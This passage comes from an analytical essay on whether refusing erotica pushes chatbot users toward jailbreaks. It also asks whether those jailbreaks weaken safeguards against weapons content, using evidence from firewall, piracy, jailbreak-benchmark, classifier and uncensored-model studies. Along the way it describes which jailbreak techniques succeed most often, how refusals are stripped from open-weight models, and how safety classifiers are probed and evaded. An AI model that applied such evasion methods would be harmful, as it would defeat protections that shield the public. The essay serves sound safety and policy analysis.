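
Another group received the same tool and some encouragement to use it. Newsletters about foreign media had no visible effect on their reading for the first two months. Then the researchers offered $2.50 for correct answers to quizzes based on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition. The students began to read the site and continued after the payments stopped. When their free subscription to the tool ended, about 23% of the group paid to renew it. People can evidently come to want blocked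 content once they have tried it. A company that allowed erotica for a few months and then withdrew it might therefore face more jailbreaking than if it had never allowed erotica.

The main result seems to suggest that people have little incentive to circumvent a restriction that has been in force from the start. That may be true of political news, but erotica is different. About 77% of the men and 62% of the women used the tool to visit a pornography site at least once, and the firewall blocks many of those sites too. (Presumably these percentages cover only students who had activated the tool, since too few did so for them to cover everyone.) These students had not recently lost access to pornography, and they visited the sites even though the researchers had told them that the tool logged their browsing. However, visiting such a site once in 18 months with a tool that is already running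 takes much less motivation than finding a tool for the purpose.

The experiment also left out the people most likely to respond. Chen and Yang excluded students who already used a circumvention tool, which removed 22% of the students from the more prestigious university. Many people who strongly wanted blocked content therefore already had a way to get it. A chatbot that has always refused erotica probably has a similar mix of users. A minority have already learned to jailbreak it or use another service, and most of the rest don't care enough to try.

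One incident in the study does look like reactance. The firewall blocked *The Economist* in April 2016 because of its coverage of China's leaders, and a group of students who noticed the block then spent more time on the magazine's site. But they may simply have wanted to read the coverage that led to the block.

### NBC's withdrawal from iTunes

On 1 December 2007, programmes from the American television network NBC disappeared from Apple's iTunes store after a dispute between the two companies over prices rather than censorship. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010), in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, used the dispute to measure how closing a lawful source affects piracy.

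The researchers recorded daily downloads from Mininova, then the most popular website for finding pirated files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. They compared downloads of older NBC episodes with those of older ABC, CBS and Fox episodes, which stayed on iTunes, over the two weeks before and after NBC's episodes were removed from iTunes. Piracy of NBC's episodes rose by 11.4% relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4% to 19.4%. No such gap appeared in the same weeks of 2008.

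Because piracy was already so common, this modest percentage represents about 48,000 extra downloads a day, roughly twice the 23,000 or so NBC episodes that iTunes had been selling daily. Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to piracy being difficult only at first. Once people have learned to use BitTorrent or overcome their scruples, each further download is free and takes little effort, so they download more than they would have bought. This explanation is plausible but not certain, since the confidence interval doesn't rule out an increase smaller than the lost sales.

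NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008. Piracy of its programmes fell by an estimated 7.7%, but this could be due to chance, and the start of the new television season made the figures noisier. If the fall really was smaller than the earlier rise, some people had kept pirating. Likewise, people who had learned to jailbreak a chatbot might continue to do so after the company lifted a ban. A presentation by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, also cites research in which piracy of ABC's programmes fell after they gained a new lawful source, the streaming service Hulu.

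The dispute also increased the supply of pirated episodes. In the two weeks after the removal, 147 older NBC episodes appeared on Mininova for the first time in the study, including whole seasons of *Saved by the Bell* and *Xena: Warrior Princess*. No older episodes from the other networks appeared for the first time in that period. A ban on erotica could increase the supply of shared jailbreaks in the same way.

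A chatbot company could use the same method to study a change in its rules, by comparing jailbreak attempts for erotica with attempts for other content before and after the change. But if a ban on erotica taught people to use jailbreaks for other purposes, attempts in the comparison group would rise too, and the company would underestimate the effect of the ban. Danaher and colleagues may have had the same problem. Piracy of the other networks' programmes rose by 5.8% over the period they studied, perhaps because people who had learned to pirate NBC's shows began to pirate others too, although it also rose in the same weeks of 2008.

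### How well do these cases fit chatbots?

The strongest reactions came from people who had lost something they used regularly. Regular users have a reason to learn how to get around a block, because they expect to do it many times. These cases are therefore a better guide to Replika in 2023 than to Claude, where few users can have formed such a habit. ChatGPT is in between, because some users will have formed one when its models were more compliant.

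Evading these blocks is also easier than jailbreaking a chatbot. A VPN takes minutes to install and then usually works for every site, and the Chinese government did not punish people for using one in 2014. A copied jailbreak prompt has the advantage of being free, but a VPN is more likely to work and takes less effort per use. The share of Instagram users who evaded the block is therefore probably well above the share of chatbot users who would respond to a new refusal with a jailbreak.

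Even the Instagram effect may have weakened when evasion became harder. VPN companies in China reported disruptions to their services from November 2014, and the government had reportedly upgraded the firewall by January 2015. A chatbot company can also make evasion harder after a wave of jailbreaks, probably faster than the Chinese government did.

The iTunes case is less comparable to chatbot jailbreaking because pirated episodes were free, which may be why people who turned to piracy downloaded so many. A subscriber who jailbreaks a chatbot still pays the same amount, so they don't have that reason to use it more.

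A VPN also works differently from a jailbreak. It hides a visitor's location so that a site doesn't apply a rule about who may enter. Using a VPN is more like giving a chatbot a false birth date, so the growth in VPN use is probably better evidence of how people would react to an age check than of how they would react to a refusal.

The availability of substitutes differs most from one kind of erotica to another. Someone who wants a pornographic video can find a similar one on another site within seconds, and the age-verification laws sent many people to XVideos. But an Instagram user can't take friends and followers to another service. Similarly, another chatbot can write a single explicit story, but is less able to replace a companion that someone has talked to for months. We should therefore expect a ban on one-off erotica mainly to send people to other chatbots, and a ban on roleplay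 with an established character to cause more jailbreaking. Substitutes also have to be close. When NBC's programmes were removed, piracy increased, but there was no detectable effect on DVD sales of the same programmes on Amazon.

The last difference is what else the tool can be used for. A VPN gets past the whole firewall at once, so people who installed one to look at photographs could immediately read about the Tiananmen Square crackdown. BitTorrent works equally well for every network's programmes. A chatbot company can protect some kinds of content much more strongly than others, so a jailbreak that produces an explicit scene may be no use to someone who wants help with a weapon.

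## Do jailbreaks written for erotica weaken protection against dangerous content?

If a jailbreak opened up everything at once, as a VPN does, people in search of love scenes could end up supplying methods to someone who wants to build a weapon. Spillover of this kind is the basis of a common argument against strict rules on erotica:

1. Refusing erotica gives many people a reason to look for jailbreaks.
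2. They share the ones that work.
3. Some of those jailbreaks also unlock dangerous help, for example with weapons.
4. Refusing erotica therefore raises the risk of serious harm.

People certainly share jailbreaks, and in WildChat the most-copied prompts with erotic names worked more than 60% of the time. It is less clear that demand for erotica leads to more jailbreak methods. A large audience can increase supply, as with the pirated NBC episodes, but people who enjoy the puzzle might post the same prompts even if every chatbot wrote erotica freely. A large audience can also make a jailbreak less useful to anyone with worse intentions, because a company can easily notice and block a prompt that thousands of people paste.

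### Jailbreaks for one topic and for many

Some jailbreaks work only on the topic they were written for. A prompt might persuade a model that an explicit scene suits a novel, but that gives the model no reason to explain how to make a nerve agent. Jailbreaks that assign the model a character can be just as narrow. Shen and colleagues found that a model playing one jailbreak's erotic character wouldn't write campaign emails. General-purpose jailbreaks such as Do Anything Now could in principle work on any topic.

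Jailbreaks written for erotica are likely to have some effect on protection against dangerous content, because models seem to use some of the same internal mechanisms for different topics. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that refusals in seven categories of harm, including adult content, share some internal features, though the effect of altering those features varied by category. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) likewise concludes that different types of harmful response share a mechanism.

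The most useful measurements come from Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories, first in plain form and then rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. The table shows how often the replies were unsafe.

| Category | Plain requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
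| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All eleven categories | 11.08% | 18.65% |

When users asked plainly, the models gave unsafe answers about weapons far less often than they produced sexual content. With jailbreaks, the difference disappeared. The same techniques made unsafe answers about weapons almost five times as common but sexual content slightly less common, perhaps because some models detected the jailbreaks and refused. This supports the idea that a model's own refusals protect dangerous topics little better than other restricted topics against a general jailbreak.

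However, similar averages don't show that the same prompts unlocked both topics. If half of the techniques worked only on weapons and the other half only on sexual content, the averages would still be similar. Maple and colleagues keep the techniques secret to avoid helping attackers, but they could safely report how well success on one topic predicts success on another. They also found that role-play and template jailbreaks were among the most effective overall, and these most resemble what people use for erotica.

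The automated judge was also unreliable. In a comparison with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share in the benchmark itself, because that error rate would have produced a reported unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and none of the reported rates exceeds 23%. But if it made more mistakes on disguised requests than on plain ones, some of the apparent rise for weapons could be due to those mistakes.

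### What dangerous help requires

Someone who wants erotica needs one good scene and can judge it by reading it, but a novice who wants to make a chemical weapon needs correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) therefore concentrates on "universal" jailbreaks, which reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a particular field. A jailbreak that is universal for chemical weapons may not work on anything else.

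Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult four-option science questions. It got 74.2% right without a jailbreak, but only 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with another, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Those jailbreaks disguised the text heavily, and a simple role-play prompt might do less damage. Still, mistakes matter more in a chemical procedure than in a love scene, because a single mistake may ruin the procedure and a reader can overlook a few in the scene.

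Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that accounts for such differences. It rates jailbreaks on how much they add to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone can turn them into a working attack, and how easy they are to find. A popular erotica prompt would get the maximum score for being easy to find. But if it added nothing to attackers' existing tools, it would rate as informational, whatever its other scores.

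### Separate classifiers for the most dangerous topics

Shared jailbreaks have made models give dangerous help in the past. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes how a team at the UK's AI Security Institute broke one leading model in about ten minutes, using a public jailbreak the team already knew. A model released six months later took more than seven hours to break. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which appears to describe the same comparison, says the attacks were meant to elicit help with biological misuse. Neither source says whether the public jailbreak had anything to do with erotica.

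The improvement didn't extend to every topic. In another of the team's comparisons, jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for requests involving biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting particular topics rather than to more intelligent models. That investment includes separate classifiers, which can block a dangerous answer even after a jailbreak has worked on the model itself.

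Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. It might allow school chemistry but forbid purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generates thousands of examples of each, including disguised ones, and the developers train classifiers on them. One classifier checks users' messages and another checks the replies.

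Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype of their classifiers by offering 405 people up to $15,000 to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a more practical version. In automated tests, that version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It also raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. But according to Anthropic, a bounty programme turned up one universal jailbreak.

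Cunningham and colleagues describe a successor that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. A check that uses very little compute screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a more powerful classifier, which judges each reply together with the message that prompted it. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged one request in 2,000, so false refusals were no more common than that.

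The evidence that the newer system is harder to break is weaker than it looks. Testers found 13 serious flaws in the older design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

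Anthropic later accepted more false refusals in exchange for stronger protection. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set that model's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would reach only those requests. When Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software flaws, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more ordinary programming requests. No one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by then. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information on chemistry and explosives, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the examples did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems.

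### Would a prompt for erotica get past these classifiers?

None of these tests reports results for prompts written for erotica, but such prompts would probably fail. They persuade the chatbot to comply, while the weapons classifier is a separate program trained to recognise weapons content. If a prompt gets the chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent in the voice of a seductive character, the classifier would probably still recognise the content. People who want love scenes also can't discover weaknesses in a weapons classifier, because their requests don't trigger it.

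The effect could depend on how a company enforces its rule on erotica. If the model declines, users learn to argue with it, but if a classifier blocks explicit replies, they have to learn how to get text past the classifier, and that skill might carry over to requests about weapons. OpenAI uses an additional safeguard against graphic erotica, so some of its users have a reason to learn this skill. But disguised text makes poor erotica, and many people would rather switch to another service than decode it.

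Spillover is a bigger concern for content that falls between erotica and weapons in severity, such as fraud or harassment. These topics may have little protection beyond the model's own refusals, which an expert may be able to get past in ten minutes. Anthropic says that its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover scams that involve no malware, though separate classifiers block some of the activities that the cybersecurity ones leave out. A jailbreak written for erotica could well help a fraudster, but a fraudster might also find a general jailbreak that people had shared for fun.

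### Models with their refusals removed

People who run an open-weight model themselves can avoid the company's classifiers and alter the model so that it hardly ever refuses. Someone may do this to get erotic roleplay, but the altered model will also rarely refuse requests for malware from anyone who downloads it.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the company 10a Labs found 3,471 uncensored models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies, many of which can run on a home computer, so removing an original doesn't take the model out of circulation. After a tool automated most of the work of altering models in late 2025, new altered models rose from about 89 a month to 338.

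10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended these models. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were document-processing tools. The remaining 31% included erotic roleplay and storytelling, coding tools and other uses. The researchers classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious. Some people may use the general chatbots for erotica, but there is clearly plenty of other demand for models that don't refuse.

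Venice.ai, which sells uncensored roleplay and explicit image generation, is the clearest example of the connection between roleplay and malicious use. It paid a well-known developer to produce an altered model, which Venice says refuses only 2.2% of requests. Other people then published 73 repackaged copies. Venice's model or its paid service appears in 77 applications, including ordinary chatbots and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot for cybercriminals.

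These figures count published models and applications, not downloads or users, so they don't measure how many people obtained dangerous help. A model that complies may also give wrong answers. About 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many laptops, and models of that size are generally less capable at chemistry than those Anthropic guards with classifiers.

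It is also unclear how many altered models were made to get around refusals of erotica. People may instead want a private chatbot, a hacking tool or answers without lectures, and hosted services that permit erotica already exist. If refusals of erotica were the main cause, open-weight models that allow it should have fewer altered versions than equally popular models that refuse it. Researchers could test this by comparing the number of altered versions per download across model families. Even if permitting erotica led people to make fewer altered models, someone who wanted malware could still download one of the thousands already available.

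### Do requests for erotica hide dangerous ones?

Permitting erotica could also make dangerous jailbreak attempts easier to investigate, because reviewers would have fewer other attempts to read. Suppose a company detects 10,000 jailbreak attempts, of which 6,600 seek erotica and 10 seek seriously dangerous help. Reviewers who read them all would find one dangerous attempt in every 1,000. If the company permitted erotica and those 6,600 attempts disappeared, 3,400 would remain, and one in every 340 would be dangerous.

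But the company can also sort attempts by topic without changing its rules. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to tell ten kinds of harmful request apart. Given one request from a category and one from outside it, the classifier scored the first higher 89% to 97% of the time, depending on the category. Suppose a similar classifier flags nine of the ten dangerous attempts and 15% of the others, which roughly matches that accuracy.

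| | Attempts to review | Dangerous attempts among them | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotica refused | 10,000 | 10 | 0.10% |
| Erotica permitted | 3,400 | 10 | 0.29% |
| Erotica refused, attempts sorted | about 1,510 | 9 | 0.60% |
| Erotica permitted, attempts sorted | about 520 | 9 | 1.7% |

Sorting raises the dangerous share twice as much as permitting erotica does, but it misses one dangerous attempt. A better classifier would help much more. If it sent only 1% of the harmless attempts to review, about 8% of the attempts reviewed would be dangerous, even with erotica still forbidden. Permitting erotica as well would reduce the work further, so the monitoring argument has some merit, but it is a weak reason to change the policy.

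Some companies already sort conversations by topic. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a fast classifier to identify those about biology and runs a check that takes more computation only on them. Sorting works less well if people disguise their topic, for instance by hiding a question about explosives in an erotic story. Permitting erotica could make that disguise more effective, because the story would no longer attract attention by itself.

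### Could permitting erotica weaken other rules?

Opponents of permitting erotica also warn of spillover, because a model that learns to ignore one restriction may start to ignore others. OpenAI's shelved adult mode seems to support them. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the models OpenAI trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, citing two people who spoke to the Financial Times. Other outlets relied on the same newspaper, so their reports aren't independent confirmation.

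According to heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, OpenAI had trouble reliably removing illegal content from the training material. If so, the models may have learned illegal themes from examples, and cleaner data would solve much of the problem. The problem would be harder to fix if the models had produced those themes after training on lawful erotica alone, because learning to write lawful content would have made them more willing to write illegal content. The news reports don't show which happened.

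Several experiments show that training a model on one subject can change its behavior well beyond that subject. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), training GPT-3.5 Turbo on just 100 harmful examples brought back several kinds of harmful answer that OpenAI had trained it to avoid. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that training a coding model on 300 harmful examples on general subjects severely weakened its resistance to requests for harmful code. Lawful erotica isn't harmful in that sense, so experiments with acceptable training material are more relevant.

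Training for roleplay is one of the closest parallels. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) trained models to play 95 characters, which raised their average roleplay score from 19.6 to 27.3 but made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models only on examples that were appropriate in their own setting, but the models then behaved the same way in settings where it was inappropriate. In tests on gender equality, the rate of bad answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%, depending on the model. A chatbot that learned to write explicit scenes for adults might similarly write them for a teenager, or about a real person.

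Even silly training data can affect a model's behaviour. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misbehaving models, trained a model on harmless toilet humour. About 4.5% of the model's coherent answers to unrelated questions then counted as misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. The figure was 5.9% after training on unusual aesthetic preferences. But automated judges can mistake crude language for harmful intent. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment* found that one marked down answers that were crude but otherwise acceptable. A study of erotica could easily have the same problem.

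More encouragingly, OpenAI reports that models it trained to give wrong answers in one narrow field became misaligned in others, while models it trained to give correct answers did not. If a model treats a well-written love scene for an adult as a correct answer, learning to write one may do little harm to its behavior in other areas.

None of these experiments trained a model on lawful erotica and then tested its refusals on other topics. A good test would train one copy of a model on erotica about consenting adults and another on the same amount of ordinary romantic fiction. The second copy is needed as a control because even harmless training can erode a model's refusals, according to earlier work summarised in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026). The opponents would have strong evidence if the copy trained on erotica became more willing to help with weapons than the one trained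 on romance, but a narrower case if it became more willing only to write illegal sexual content.

Developers may also be able to permit erotica without making the model permissive for everyone. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) trained a model to follow written safety settings, which a provider could review and apply to particular users. Verified adults could get a setting that allows explicit fiction while everyone else keeps the stricter one. The model would still have to keep the settings separate, and the experiments on context suggest that this is difficult.

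Separate classifiers weaken both spillover arguments for weapons. Retraining a chatbot to write love scenes doesn't change the classifier that checks its replies for nerve agents, and a jailbreak for love scenes doesn't defeat it. The rules most at risk are the ones closest to erotica, where a forbidden scene may differ from a permitted one only in a character's age or in whether the character is a real person.
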